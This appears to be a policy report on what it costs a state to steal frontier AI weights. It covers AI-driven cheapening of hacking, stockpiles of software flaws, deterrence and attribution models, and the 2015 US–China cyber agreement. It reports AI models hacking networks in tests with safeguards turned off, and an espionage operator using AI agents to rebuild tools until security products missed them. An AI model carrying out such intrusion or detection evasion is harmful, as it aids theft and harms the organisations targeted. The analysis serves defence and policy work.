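At the hourly rates Bowley used, $168 buys roughly one hour of an expert's time. An expert who needs 14 hours to break into the easier network is unlikely to break into the harder one in an hour. For this kind of work, AI therefore seems to have gone from costing more than a human expert to costing perhaps a tenth as much in about eight months. This inference is rough because it compares two different tests, but the gap is large enough that AI would still be cheaper even if the estimates were considerably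 wrong.

The test is much less informative about the cost of stealing from a defended AI laboratory. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the test conditions. The network had automated security controls but no security team watching and responding, so the models did not have to stay hidden. A setup error gave them more access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no passwords, but AISI considered their starting position similar to that of an attacker who already had a foothold. The $168 therefore mostly reflects the cost of moving around inside a network and excludes much of the cost of getting in. The network was also smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so there were fewer ways in but also less to search.

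AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so a foreign state cannot simply buy the same service for $168. It has to get round the safeguards, use a domestic or open-weight model, or obtain the weights of a better one. However, AISI regards the results as a minimum, and the models had no internet access during the test.

AI may have reduced the cost of hiding less than the cost of other parts of the operation. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular compared that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on separate hacking skills. Average success rose from 94% to 100% in simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% in finding and exploiting flaws, but only from 51% to 52% in evading detection. GPT-6 Astra also failed against fully hardened targets. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, may do better. But if hiding accounts for a large share of a state's costs, as it apparently did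 for Stuxnet, cheaper break-ins save the state less than the AISI result might suggest.

If hands-on hacking makes up 60% of an operation's cost, AI that did all of it for free would cut the total by 60%. The remaining 40% might include recruiting an employee or tampering with equipment before delivery. The Stuxnet operation reportedly needed a recruit. According to SecurityWeek, *De Volkskrant* found that Dutch intelligence recruited an engineer in 2005, a couple of years before the attack, to get the software into the Iranian plant. Accounts differ on who delivered it and how. A language model might help an agency choose and approach a recruit, but a person would still have to enter the building.

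Cheaper labour can also raise p, the chance of success, because the attacker can try more routes. An OC4 budget of $10 million would pay for almost 60,000 runs at $168 each. Many of those runs would fail for the same reason, and a security team would notice some of them, so the attacker would not get 60,000 independent chances. But a shortage of people no longer limits a state to investigating only a few routes.

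All these prices will probably keep changing quickly. AISI measures the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete by how long the same tasks take human experts. In February, it estimated that the length models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Newer models then beat that trend. Even at the February rate, the length grows almost sixfold in a year, so a defence that takes a year to build will face much better automated attackers than those its designers tested it against.

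### Weaker attackers, stronger attackers and defenders

AI has made the most visible difference to attackers who could not previously afford skilled staff. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A hacktivist, several criminals and a state espionage operator each attacked multiple victims in campaigns that would have required many skilled people a year earlier. In one criminal case, the attacker used a single stolen developer credential to gain full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, the attacker used an AI service with a stolen key for about three weeks, so somebody else paid for the AI. These cases show what is possible, not how common it is, because Anthropic chose them for being notable and mainly sees misuse of its own models.

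*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports a similar change in Britain. The NCSC found in November that ready-made hacking software, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones, had cut attackers' costs, but it added that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". Cheap automation mostly helps these attackers against organisations that have neglected basic precautions. A frontier developer near SL3 should have fixed most of those weaknesses.

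Weaker attackers also get new capabilities later. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones by about seven months on The Last Ones and cost a fraction as much to run. If the same delay held for Zero Energy, by mid-2027 a criminal group could download a model able to break into it. AISI warns against assuming the delay will be the same, because its comparison does not predict whether open models will repeat the big advances closed ones made in 2026.

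States are saving money too. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage operator whose activity matches public reporting on the group Midnight Blizzard. The operator used AI to monitor whether security products detected its tools, and when they did, AI agents modified and rebuilt the tools until the products no longer recognised them. Spies used to have to pay people to write a replacement each time security companies learned to detect a tool. Automation removes much of that cost, at least where the defence relies on recognising known software.

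AI probably lowers costs proportionally more for weak attackers, because they lacked skilled labour most. Stronger states still have the advantage against a well-defended laboratory, since they can combine cheap automated hacking with insiders, hardware specialists and long experience of staying hidden. The saving is less likely to change a top-tier state's decision. To use invented figures, a state willing to spend $200 million on a theft would go ahead whether it cost $10 million or $4 million. A group that could spend only $1 million could afford an attempt for the first time if the cost fell from $2 million to $800,000. Falling costs are therefore likely to add new thieves more often than they persuade the strongest states to start. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC similarly expects AI to make hostile actors faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing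 their goals.

Defenders can use the same models. AISI spent two weeks using frontier models to look for configuration errors in a test version of its own research platform, and found and fixed several real problems. Software makers are repairing flaws at a record rate. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said that the developers of Linux, the operating system on most servers, fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Officials had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Each repair removes a flaw that a state might have been relying on, so AI could raise some costs and lower others for states with large collections of unknown flaws.

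Attackers still seem to gain more from AI than defenders do. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC technologist, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). One likely reason is that an attacker loses little when an automated agent makes a mistake on somebody else's network, while a company that lets an agent change its live systems may cut off its customers. Defenders also have to install each fix everywhere it is needed, and an attacker can use any machine they miss.

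Frontier developers are better placed than most defenders because they have their strongest models before anyone else, can run them without the public safeguards, and can afford to search their own networks continuously. This advantage is greatest against flaws in software and configuration. It is smaller against bribed employees and compromised suppliers, where AI has also done least to reduce a state's costs.

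## The loss of capabilities that an operation exposes

A state can reuse its intrusion tools, which makes them cheap, until somebody discovers them. The state may then lose a discovered tool against every target, not just the one that found it. For a well-equipped state, this capability burn can be a far greater loss than the money an operation costs.

Suppose an intelligence service uses an unknown flaw in a popular server program to read the mail of 20 foreign ministries, and its government values this intelligence at $100 million a year. The service could use the same flaw to enter an AI company for an extra $1 million. If the theft raises the chance of losing the flaw before next year from 20% to 70%, the expected loss is half the value of next year's intelligence, or $50 million. The loss is larger if the flaw would otherwise have remained usable beyond next year.

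The loss spreads because the AI company would tell the program's maker, which would send a fix to all its customers, including the ministries. Investigators also publish the traces that an intrusion leaves, which other victims can use to find implants that have been in their networks for years. Similarly, a recruited employee who gets caught can no longer supply any of the other secrets they had access to, and the way they were recruited may lead investigators to other recruits.

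Many operations expose little of value, because an intelligence service will normally use the least valuable tool that works, such as a stolen password. The risk of losing capabilities discourages a theft only if the target's defences can defeat the tools that the state can easily spare.

### A model of when to use a tool

*Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) models a state's decision to use a tool now or save it. The state holds one tool, which may combine several software flaws with an insider or a deception. Each year it sees what is at stake and either uses the tool or waits. It knows how often the stakes are high, but not when they will next be high.

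| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| s | Stakes: what the state would gain by using the tool this year |
| T | Threshold: the state uses the tool when s is at least T |
| G(T) | The average gain in the years when the state uses the tool |
| S | Stealth: the chance that the tool still works next year if the state uses it now |
| P | Persistence: the chance that the tool still works next year if the state does not use it now |
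| w | Discount factor: what a gain next year is worth compared with the same gain today, typically 0.9 |
| R | The value of the tool to the state, counting all future years |

Axelrod and Iliev write V for the tool's value, but this report uses R because V already stands for the added value of the weights. Persistence, P, is unrelated to p, the chance that a theft succeeds.

If the state uses the tool, it gains G(T) on average and has a chance S of still holding a working tool next year. That chance is worth wSR today. If it waits, it gains nothing this year, but its chance of holding a working tool next year is P, which is worth wPR today. Weighting the two cases by how often they occur gives the value of the tool:

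R = Pr(s ≥ T)[G(T) + wSR] + [1 − Pr(s ≥ T)]wPR

R appears on both sides because the state faces the same choice again next year. Solving for it gives:

R = Pr(s ≥ T)G(T) / [1 − wP + Pr(s ≥ T)w(P − S)]

Axelrod and Iliev calculate R for each possible threshold and choose the threshold with the highest value. There is also a direct route from their equation. Using the tool at stakes s is worth s + wSR, and waiting is worth wPR. At the threshold the two are equal, so:

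T = wR(P − S)

The right-hand side is the expected capability burn. Using the tool lowers its chance of working next year by P − S, and a working tool next year is worth wR today. For an operation that depends on one tool, T therefore equals B in the decision rule. The stakes are the rule's other terms, pV − C − qD, and the state goes ahead when they exceed B.

For a numerical example, let the stakes be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The chance of reaching the threshold is then 1 − T, and the average gain above it is (1 + T)/2. Putting these into the equations gives a quadratic:

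aT² − 2(1 − wS)T + a = 0, where a = w(P − S)

With w = 0.9, S = 0.3 and P = 0.8, a is 0.45 and 1 − wS is 0.73, so T is about 0.345. If P falls to 0.5, a is 0.18 and T drops to about 0.125. The table shows two more cases.

| Persistence P | Stealth S | Value of the tool R | Threshold T | Share of years in which the state uses a working tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.77 | 0.345 | 66% |
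| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.402 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.125 | 87% |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.174 | 83% |

### Better detection and faster patching

Better detection lowers S, because a state that uses its tool is more likely to lose it. When S falls from 0.3 to 0.1 in the example, the threshold rises from 0.345 to 0.402, and the state saves the tool for more important occasions. This protects minor targets, but frontier weights may be the kind of target the state is saving it for. Good detection at banks and ministries could even lead a state to keep a rare tool until it targets an AI company.

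In this model, capability burn never deters a state from attacking the most valuable target, because waiting can at best bring an equally good opportunity later, when the tool may have stopped working. Even if a tool would last forever unused and was certain to fail after one use, the state in the example would use it whenever the stakes were above about 0.63.

A state might still want to save a tool for something more important than stealing AI weights, such as disabling an enemy's communications in a war. Axelrod and Iliev find that states should be more patient when rare events matter far more than ordinary ones. In their example, P is 0.8, S is 0.4 and the roll of a die sets the stakes. With an ordinary die, the best policy is to use the tool on a 3 or higher. If the faces are instead worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, it is best to wait for at least an 8, which is the fourth face. But a tool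 built to get into cloud servers may be useless against a military radio network.

Faster patching lowers P and has the same trade-off as rebuilding a network often. It removes some of a state's tools but prompts the state to use the rest sooner and for smaller gains. Patching probably lowers S as well, since a fix disables the tool whether or not the state has used it. In the last row of the table, S falls in proportion to P, and the threshold still drops by about half, to 0.174.

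### How well the model fits real decisions

Stuxnet is one of four cases that Axelrod and Iliev discuss. It relied on four previously unknown flaws, so it probably would not have stayed usable for long. It was also stealthy, escaping detection for 17 months, and the stakes were high. All three conditions favour using it early, as the attackers apparently did.

Iran's later attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco spread to 30,000 workstations but had little stealth. Aramco noticed it quickly and cleaned up within four days. Axelrod and Iliev presume that Iran's leaders accepted this because they urgently wanted to show they were not passive.

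The Chinese army's routine espionage against foreign companies is harder to explain, because the army used its tools when the stakes were only moderate. It may have expected the tools to become useless soon, or expected careless victims not to notice them.

In the last case, an economic one, China cut off rare-earth exports in 2010 during a dispute with Japan over a detained fishing captain. Japan released the captain within three days, but importing countries then invested in other suppliers. Axelrod and Iliev think China should have saved this leverage for a more important dispute.

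These cases are illustrations more than tests, since Axelrod and Iliev estimated stealth and persistence after they knew what had happened. The espionage case is the closest to weight theft, and a service that routinely risks its tools for ordinary company secrets is unlikely to hold them back when the target is a frontier model. The rare-earth case suggests that governments sometimes ignore the value of waiting.

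In *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, Paulson and Griffin argue that the model defines the stakes poorly and that politicians in a polarised setting treat every situation as high-stakes. They also object that the stakes do not depend on time, so a threshold is little help in deciding when to act. They add that the model leaves out losses that follow discovery, such as the diplomatic harm after Germany learned that Angela Merkel's phone had been bugged.

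Their own version replaces the threshold with a choice of when to deploy the tool. If gains and losses stay constant or shrink at a steady rate, it is best to deploy immediately or never. If the gains change randomly, the best date can vary widely. In one set of simulations over ten periods, small random changes usually favoured waiting until the end, while changes ten times as large favoured deploying around the first period.

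Omitting later losses matters less here, because the decision rule includes them separately as qD. The objection about stakes is more serious for AI. A government that believes each new frontier model could decide its future will put every model above the threshold, so the risk of exposing and losing a tool will never deter it.

### AI and the supply of unknown flaws

In 2014, a state could reasonably assume that an unused flaw would last. Axelrod and Iliev cite evidence that, over three years, other researchers independently rediscovered only about 3% to 5% of the hundreds of flaws found in the Chrome and Firefox browsers. That implies that P, the chance that an unused flaw stays usable, was close to 1. They predicted that P would fall if people put more effort into finding flaws, and that states would then use their tools sooner. They were writing about a growing market for flaws, but AI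 has since greatly increased the effort put into finding them.

The largest public example is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026. It gives companies and software maintainers access to Claude Mythos Preview so they can find flaws in their own products. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*. Much of the AI industry runs on their cloud services and chips. Early finds included a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg. Automated tests had run the faulty line in FFmpeg five million times without detecting the flaw. A state that had found either flaw early could have kept it for many years.

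Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that after a month, the project's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox. Researchers had found just over 400 serious flaws in the browser in the three years to 2012, although the two counts may not use the same standard. By October, Anthropic had reported at least 129,000 verified flaws from the project between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). It expected the true impact to be at least five times higher, because only some partners had answered its survey. In October, Anthropic also moved the project's members into a larger programme for vetted security teams.

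A state that already knows of a flaw can keep using it against customers until the maker writes a fix and they install it. Writing and installing fixes has been much slower than finding flaws. By late May, maintainers of open-source software, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers, had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them, and some had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

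VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is harsher. Of the 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public record of open-source flaws on 2 November, only 217 were marked "fixed". Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since early September but only 15 fixes. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data. VulnCheck's count is also low. KIberblick compared it with Anthropic's own dashboard, which lists 5,087 flaws reported to maintainers, who have published fixes for 629 of them.

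By the higher of the two counts, maintainers had fixed about one in eight of the flaws reported to them and fewer than 2% of all the flaws found. Neither count includes fixes that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco make quietly in their own products. Commercial software has therefore probably improved faster than the public record suggests, but most of the open-source flaws a state has collected may still be usable.

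The state cannot be sure of that, however, because it does not know which of the flaws it holds others have already found. A contributor to a security mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026) called parallel discovery the biggest risk, since a model that finds a bug for a defender can also find it for an attacker. Likewise, if a state uses an AI model to find a flaw, a defender with a similar model may find it soon after.

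VulnCheck's figures offer some evidence of this. In two months, the number of findings marked as duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670, about 4% of the total, which VulnCheck takes as a sign that other people are finding the same flaws first. But Anthropic updates its record in occasional large batches, so part of the jump may reflect the timing of those updates.

Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for unknown flaws, is shortening its disclosure deadline for this reason. Silvanovich (2026) writes in *Policy and Disclosure* that the team now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year. It publishes the details of each flaw 90 days after telling the maker, and will cut this to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. If software makers fix the flaws within the shorter deadlines, states will lose the use of them much sooner.

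AI also lowers S, because a victim may need only a vague idea of how the attacker got in. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose AI agents found a flaw from a rough description of what it involved. An AI company that knew only which program an intruder had used might be able to find the flaw without recovering the intruder's tool. According to Silvanovich, other attackers can also work out the flaw from a fix almost immediately after its release. The state then loses its exclusive use of the flaw, and somebody may turn it against the state's own networks.

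### Does a shrinking stockpile make states more careful?

Even the biggest intelligence services may hold few software flaws that are unknown to the vendor. Jason Healey, a cyber-conflict researcher at Columbia University, estimated that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had only dozens, while most of his audience had guessed hundreds (Fortune, 2016). He based his estimate on interviews, public documents and budget information. The figure is old and covers only one country.

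The number of usable flaws in a small stockpile depends heavily on how long each one lasts. Suppose a service finds four useful flaws a year, each has a 90% chance of lasting another year, and none are lost through use. Its stockpile settles at about 40. If the chance falls to 50%, the stockpile settles at 8, and the service would have to find 20 flaws a year to get back to 40. The effect is even larger for operations that need several flaws at once. If an operation needs four flaws, the chance that all four last the year is 66% when each has a 90% chance, and 6% when each has a 50% chance.

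The cryptographer Matthew Green expects something like this. *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) summarises his argument that software companies could use AI to find and fix flaws before anyone exploits them. Green was discussing the tools governments use to hack suspects' phones and computers, but intelligence agencies also depend on unknown flaws. Healey now argues, in *After the Flood* (Daniel, 2026), that the coming flood of flaws requires the US government to change how it decides which ones to keep for its own operations.

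The supply of flaws may not run out, though. Axelrod and Iliev note that new software versions constantly add new flaws, and The Hacker News cites research showing that AI-written fixes can introduce security problems. It is also unclear how many of the flaws that defenders are now fixing were in any state's collection. VulnCheck knows of attacks using only 2 of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that it credits to Anthropic. That suggests little overlap with the flaws that attackers use, but attacks by a skilled intelligence service may never be discovered.

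A smaller stockpile can make capability burn less or more serious. Each flaw is worth less because it will not last, so losing it matters less. But if the state has few other ways into an important network, losing this one may cut off everything it collects there. The model leaves out this scarcity because it values a single tool by itself.

Which effect is larger depends mostly on how easily the state can replace what it loses. The most a state can lose from burn is the resources it spends on a replacement and the intelligence it misses in the meantime. AI makes replacements easier to find in ordinary software, since states can run the same kind of search as Anthropic's partners, so burn has probably become a weaker deterrent for those flaws. Replacements will be harder to find in a network whose owner searches it continuously with the best models, and a state may be reluctant to use its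 last working flaw there.

The timing of the change could also encourage theft in the next year or two. Defenders are finding flaws quickly but fixing them slowly, so many of a state's tools probably still work. Project Zero has also announced its shorter deadlines in advance. A state that already has a way to reach a frontier developer's weights therefore has less reason to wait for a better model than it would have had in 2014.

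Software fixes are much less effective against the other capabilities a state might expose. An update cannot remove a recruited engineer, and tampered hardware may stay in place until somebody replaces the machine. Placing an agent at a chip supplier can take years, so a state has much more reason to hesitate if the only remaining way to get the weights puts such an agent at risk.

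## Diplomatic and escalation risk

A state that steals weights risks expelled diplomats, sanctions or, at the extreme, an armed response. In the decision rule, qD stands for this expected penalty. Before the thief suffers any of it, somebody must detect the intrusion, investigators must trace it to the right state, the victim's government must decide to respond, and the response must do some harm:

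qD = detection × attribution × willingness to respond × harm

The first two factors make up q and the last two make up D. Because all four factors multiply, moderate doubt at each step makes the expected penalty small. If the chance of detection is 50%, the chance of attribution after detection is 60%, and the chance of a response after attribution is 30%, the thief has a 9% chance of punishment. In the earlier invented example, the theft brought an average gain of 200 units before any punishment. The penalty would have to exceed about 2,200 units for that theft to bring an average loss. If the victim's government were certain to respond once it knew the culprit, a penalty of about 670 units would be enough.

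The more a response would harm the thief, the less likely the victim's government is to carry it out, because harsher responses also hurt the victim more and invite retaliation. Suppose a public rebuke is certain and would do the thief 10 units of harm, sanctions are 30% likely and would do 300, and a military strike is 1% likely and would do 5,000. The expected harm is 10, 90 and 50 units respectively, so sanctions deter most.

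### Why governments usually tolerate espionage

Nearly all governments spy, and they rarely punish each other severely for it. In 2015 US officials suspected China of hacking the Office of Personnel Management, the agency that keeps records on federal employees. James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, said "you have to kind of salute the Chinese for what they did" and added that the United States would not have hesitated to do the same (Segal 2022, *U.S. Responses to the China Cyber Challenge*).

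The US government expects all states to hack for national security but regards hacking private companies for commercial gain as illegitimate. Chinese officials have often called this hypocritical, and Segal notes that several close US allies also spy for commercial advantage.

Under the American distinction, stealing frontier weights could count as either commercial theft or ordinary spying. The weights belong to a private company, and a state that stole them could pass them to its own firms, but its army and intelligence services could use them too. A theft for military use would be closer to ordinary spying. The more governments treat AI as a matter of national security, the harder it is for them to argue that it is off limits to spies.

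Stealing the design of an advanced weapon has not always brought a severe response. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) says that China obtained plans for the American F-35 fighter by hacking, which helped it build a similar aircraft faster and more cheaply. In 2014 the United States charged a Chinese businessman, Su Bin, with stealing technology related to the F-35 and two other military aircraft. He pleaded guilty in 2016, according to FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016). His prosecution did very little harm to the Chinese state.

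A government might react more strongly to the loss of weights if it believed that its safety depended on its lead in AI. In 2011 the United States reserved the right to use "all necessary means" against hostile acts in cyberspace, and in 2018 it declared that it might answer a cyberattack with nuclear weapons. But a government would first have to decide that copying a file counts as a hostile act of that kind. The main purpose of punishment would be to discourage the next theft, and the victim may hesitate if the stolen model has made the thief more dangerous. The response would probably fall somewhere between charging individual hackers and imposing broad economic sanctions, but this is a guess because no publicly confirmed theft has tested it.

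### How uncertain attribution weakens a threat

Baliga and colleagues model a defender that faces several possible attackers. One of them gets a chance to attack and decides whether to take it. The defender sees evidence, which may be misleading, and decides whom to punish, if anyone. It can make three kinds of mistake.

| Mistake | What the defender gets wrong | Example from Baliga and colleagues |
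|---|---|---|
| False alarm | It perceives an attack that did not happen | In 2018 the Democratic National Committee reported an apparent Russian attempt on its voter database. The Michigan Democratic Party had hired the hackers as a test. |
| Detection failure | It misses a real attack | Iran blamed faulty parts, incompetence or domestic sabotage while Stuxnet was damaging its centrifuges. |
| Misidentification | It blames the wrong attacker | Investigators first attributed the 2016 hack of the Democratic National Committee to a lone Romanian. US authorities later blamed Russian agencies. |

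An attacker in the model compares its chance of punishment if it attacks, q₁, with its chance if it holds back, q₀, since a false alarm could bring punishment anyway. With H for the harm that punishment does, the attack is worthwhile when

pV − C − B > (q₁ − q₀)H

Only the difference between the two chances deters. A state that expects sanctions whatever it does has little reason to hold back.

The defender punishes a suspect only when it is sure enough of the suspect's guilt. How sure it must be depends on how much it gains by punishing the culprit compared with how much it loses by punishing an innocent state. If the gain is a quarter of that loss, it must be at least 75% sure.

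The victim's confidence about who stole the weights depends on each suspect's reputation as well as the evidence. Suppose the traces of a theft are three times as likely to appear if state A did it as if state B did, and both states attempt such thefts equally often. The victim should then be 75% sure that A is guilty. If B starts trying three times as often as A, the victim should be only 50% sure, given the same traces. A victim that requires 70% certainty would punish A in the first case and nobody in the second, even though A's behaviour has not changed.

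Baliga and colleagues prove a general version of this result. When one attacker becomes more aggressive, the others also attack more, because the victim is more likely to suspect the aggressive one. Some attackers also plant false clues. According to American authorities, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. Russian hackers have also used Iranian tools in the Middle East.

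Better attribution usually strengthens deterrence, but it can backfire. In one example, Iran faces Israel and Saudi Arabia and retaliates only when it is more than 75% sure who attacked. At first, Iran misses a third of Israeli attacks, and one kind of evidence points only to Saudi Arabia. Israel takes 80% of its chances to attack and Saudi Arabia takes 50%. Iran then learns to detect every Israeli attack, but the newly detected ones produce the same evidence as Saudi attacks. Iran can no longer retaliate on that evidence, so Saudi Arabia attacks more. As a result, Iran's confidence that an apparent Israeli attack came from Israel falls from 76% to 67%. This is below its threshold, so Iran stops retaliating altogether, and both countries attack at every opportunity.

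More precise evidence can also raise the standard of proof. Suppose US investigators discover a piece of code that only North Korea uses. An attack from North Korean servers without that code is then weaker evidence that North Korea was responsible than it was before. In a second example from Baliga and colleagues, better evidence raises the share of opportunities the attacker uses from one in four to one in three.

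The model suggests that a government should announce its policy in advance, respond more firmly when the evidence is clear, and sometimes respond less when it is very ambiguous. The government should focus on the adversaries that are easiest to deter, who may not be the most aggressive. Wolitzky told MIT News that always retaliating against Russia and China would give North Korea and Iran impunity. *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) adds that a defender that cannot attribute attacks perfectly can still sometimes deter an attacker by signalling its power to retaliate.

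Baliga and colleagues assume that a defender always benefits from punishing a culprit it has identified. That is doubtful for espionage, where willingness is often the weakest of the four factors. Their result about hiding is still useful to AI companies. When a company is at or just below SL3, many states and some criminal groups could plausibly have stolen its weights. If its defences could stop everyone except a few top-tier states, a theft would immediately narrow the list of suspects. Better security therefore raises q as well as lowering p, although the remaining suspects could still hide behind one another.

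### The 2015 agreement between Obama and Xi

The best-documented attempt to change a state's espionage through threats began in 2013. In February, the security company Mandiant reported that a unit of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) was behind attacks on 115 companies in the United States. Segal writes that the US government had hesitated to confront China publicly because it did not want to reveal its detection methods and needed Beijing's help with the world economy, Iran and North Korea. President Obama then raised the issue with President Xi. In May 2014, the Justice Department charged five PLA officers with stealing trade secrets from US companies.

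In April 2015 Obama signed an order authorising sanctions on people and companies that profit from hacking. That summer, news reports suggested his administration was ready to use it against Chinese state-owned companies and senior officials. On 16 September, just before Xi's first summit in Washington, Obama called the theft of trade secrets "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*. Sanctions would have overshadowed the visit, so Beijing sent Meng Jianzhu, one of the Communist Party's highest-ranking officials, to negotiate.

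The two presidents announced an agreement on 25 September. The White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015) gives its terms:

- Neither government will "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets, with the intent of giving companies or commercial sectors a competitive advantage.
- Each will respond promptly to the other's requests for information and help with malicious cyber activity. Each will also cooperate with investigations as far as its laws allow and provide updates on the results.
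- Both will promote norms of state behaviour in cyberspace and create a group of senior experts to discuss them.
- Senior officials will meet twice a year to review how well each side answers requests, starting by the end of 2015, and will set up a hotline.

The terms included no penalty for a breach and did not cover spying for military or political purposes. A state that stole weights for its armed forces could plausibly claim to have kept such a promise. Obama left open the possibility of sanctions. He said the question now was "are words followed by actions" (White House, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China*, 2015).

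FireEye, which owned Mandiant, tracked 72 groups that it suspected of being based in China or serving Chinese interests. It counted 262 successful intrusions by these groups between early 2013 and May 2016, including 182 in the United States. Published accounts of its monthly figures vary slightly. *A New Old Threat* (Segal and Laskai) gives 60 for February 2013 and fewer than 10 for May 2016. *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (FCW, 2016) gives more than 70 for April 2014 and fewer than 5 for May 2016. *China backed off from hacking U.S. companies* (Johnson, 2018) gives fewer than 30 for the months just before the agreement.

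By these figures, more than half of the decline happened before the agreement. FireEye dates the start of the decline to mid-2014, over a year before the agreement, and offers three explanations: China's military and political reforms, public exposure of its operations, and US pressure. The timing is consistent with US pressure, because the decline began soon after the charges against the PLA officers. Kevin Mandia of FireEye also counted the threat of sanctions among the causes, according to NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in the US*.

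Xi was also centralising the armed forces and stopping officers from using state resources for their own purposes. At the end of 2015, China moved its military hackers into a new Strategic Support Force. These changes could have reduced theft from companies even without any foreign threat.

Segal and Laskai suggest that Beijing may never have intended to stop commercial espionage. It may have been moving that work from the PLA to more skilled hackers in the Ministry of State Security, and it gained a diplomatic advantage by promising a change it had already planned. FireEye could count only the intrusions it detected, so a move to stealthier methods would also look like a decline. One group apparently stopped attacking organisations in the United States but broke into others in Taiwan, India and Japan.

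The intrusions never stopped completely. FireEye saw 13 groups break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan after the agreement. By 2018 several security companies were reporting renewed activity, and Johnson lists AI and cloud computing among the targets. The hackers were now using more off-the-shelf tools, which made them harder to identify. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement but that attacks had dropped dramatically since 2015, according to Reuters' *U.S. accuses China of violating cyber espionage agreement*.

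The threat of sanctions almost certainly helped produce the agreement, since Beijing sent a senior negotiator as soon as sanctions seemed likely. The threat's effect on the hacking is much less certain. China could lower its risk of punishment by improving its stealth, which was a smaller sacrifice than giving up the secrets. The threat also lost force when the Trump administration imposed tariffs and technology restrictions for other reasons. In the model's terms, q₀ had risen, so China had less to gain from restraint. Frontier weights would be far more tempting than most of the trade secrets in these cases, so a threat that only reduced ordinary commercial espionage might not protect them.

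### Indictments and sanctions since 2015

The United States continued to charge foreign hackers. *Persistent Enforcement* (2020) counts 23 further sets of charges against people from China, Russia, North Korea, Iran and Syria, some for online influence operations. Most of the accused Chinese hackers live in China and will probably never appear in an American court.

Goldsmith and Williams (2018) made an early case against indictments in *The Failure of the United States' Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy*. Brookings' *The dubious strategy of indicting the Chinese Equifax hackers* repeats their view that the strategy looks like a "spectacular failure" as deterrence, because China's state-sponsored theft had not meaningfully diminished. Segal also concludes that indictments and public attribution have neither deterred nor slowed Chinese operations. The continuing thefts make a large deterrent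 effect unlikely but do not rule out a small one.

Supporters argue that indictments serve other purposes, because they show how well the United States can attribute attacks and the evidence may persuade allies to join in. Thirteen other countries joined or supported the American accusation over Cloud Hopper, a campaign that reached companies through their IT suppliers. But allies have been slow to impose penalties. The European Union took almost two years to place travel restrictions on two people over Cloud Hopper. Segal attributes this reluctance to trade with China, fear of retaliation and more urgent diplomatic priorities.

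Segal would prefer sanctions on the companies, universities and individuals that benefit from stolen technology. The Commerce Department set a precedent in 2018 when it banned exports of US technology to a Chinese chipmaker accused of recruiting people to steal from the American company Micron. Sanctions could hurt their targets more than an indictment would, because they affect businesses that need foreign customers or equipment. They would be less effective against an intelligence service that kept stolen weights for itself, unless they also affected the country's wider AI industry.

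### Proposed penalties for copying AI models

In 2026 a similar debate began about Chinese companies that copy American models by distillation. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) argues that companies that copy models have much to gain and almost nothing to lose. It proposes penalties in three phases, each with clear conditions for lifting them:

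1. The Commerce Department would put DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax on its Entity List, and would normally refuse licences to export American technology to them.
2. The president would declare a national emergency over the misappropriation of American AI. A new order would stop US cloud companies from supplying the three with computing power for training. It would also allow sanctions on executives, engineers and the operators of the fake accounts used for copying. Other measures would restrict the companies' access to US investment and government contracts.
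3. If the copying continued, the government would block all dealings with the companies and threaten the foreign cloud providers that serve them.

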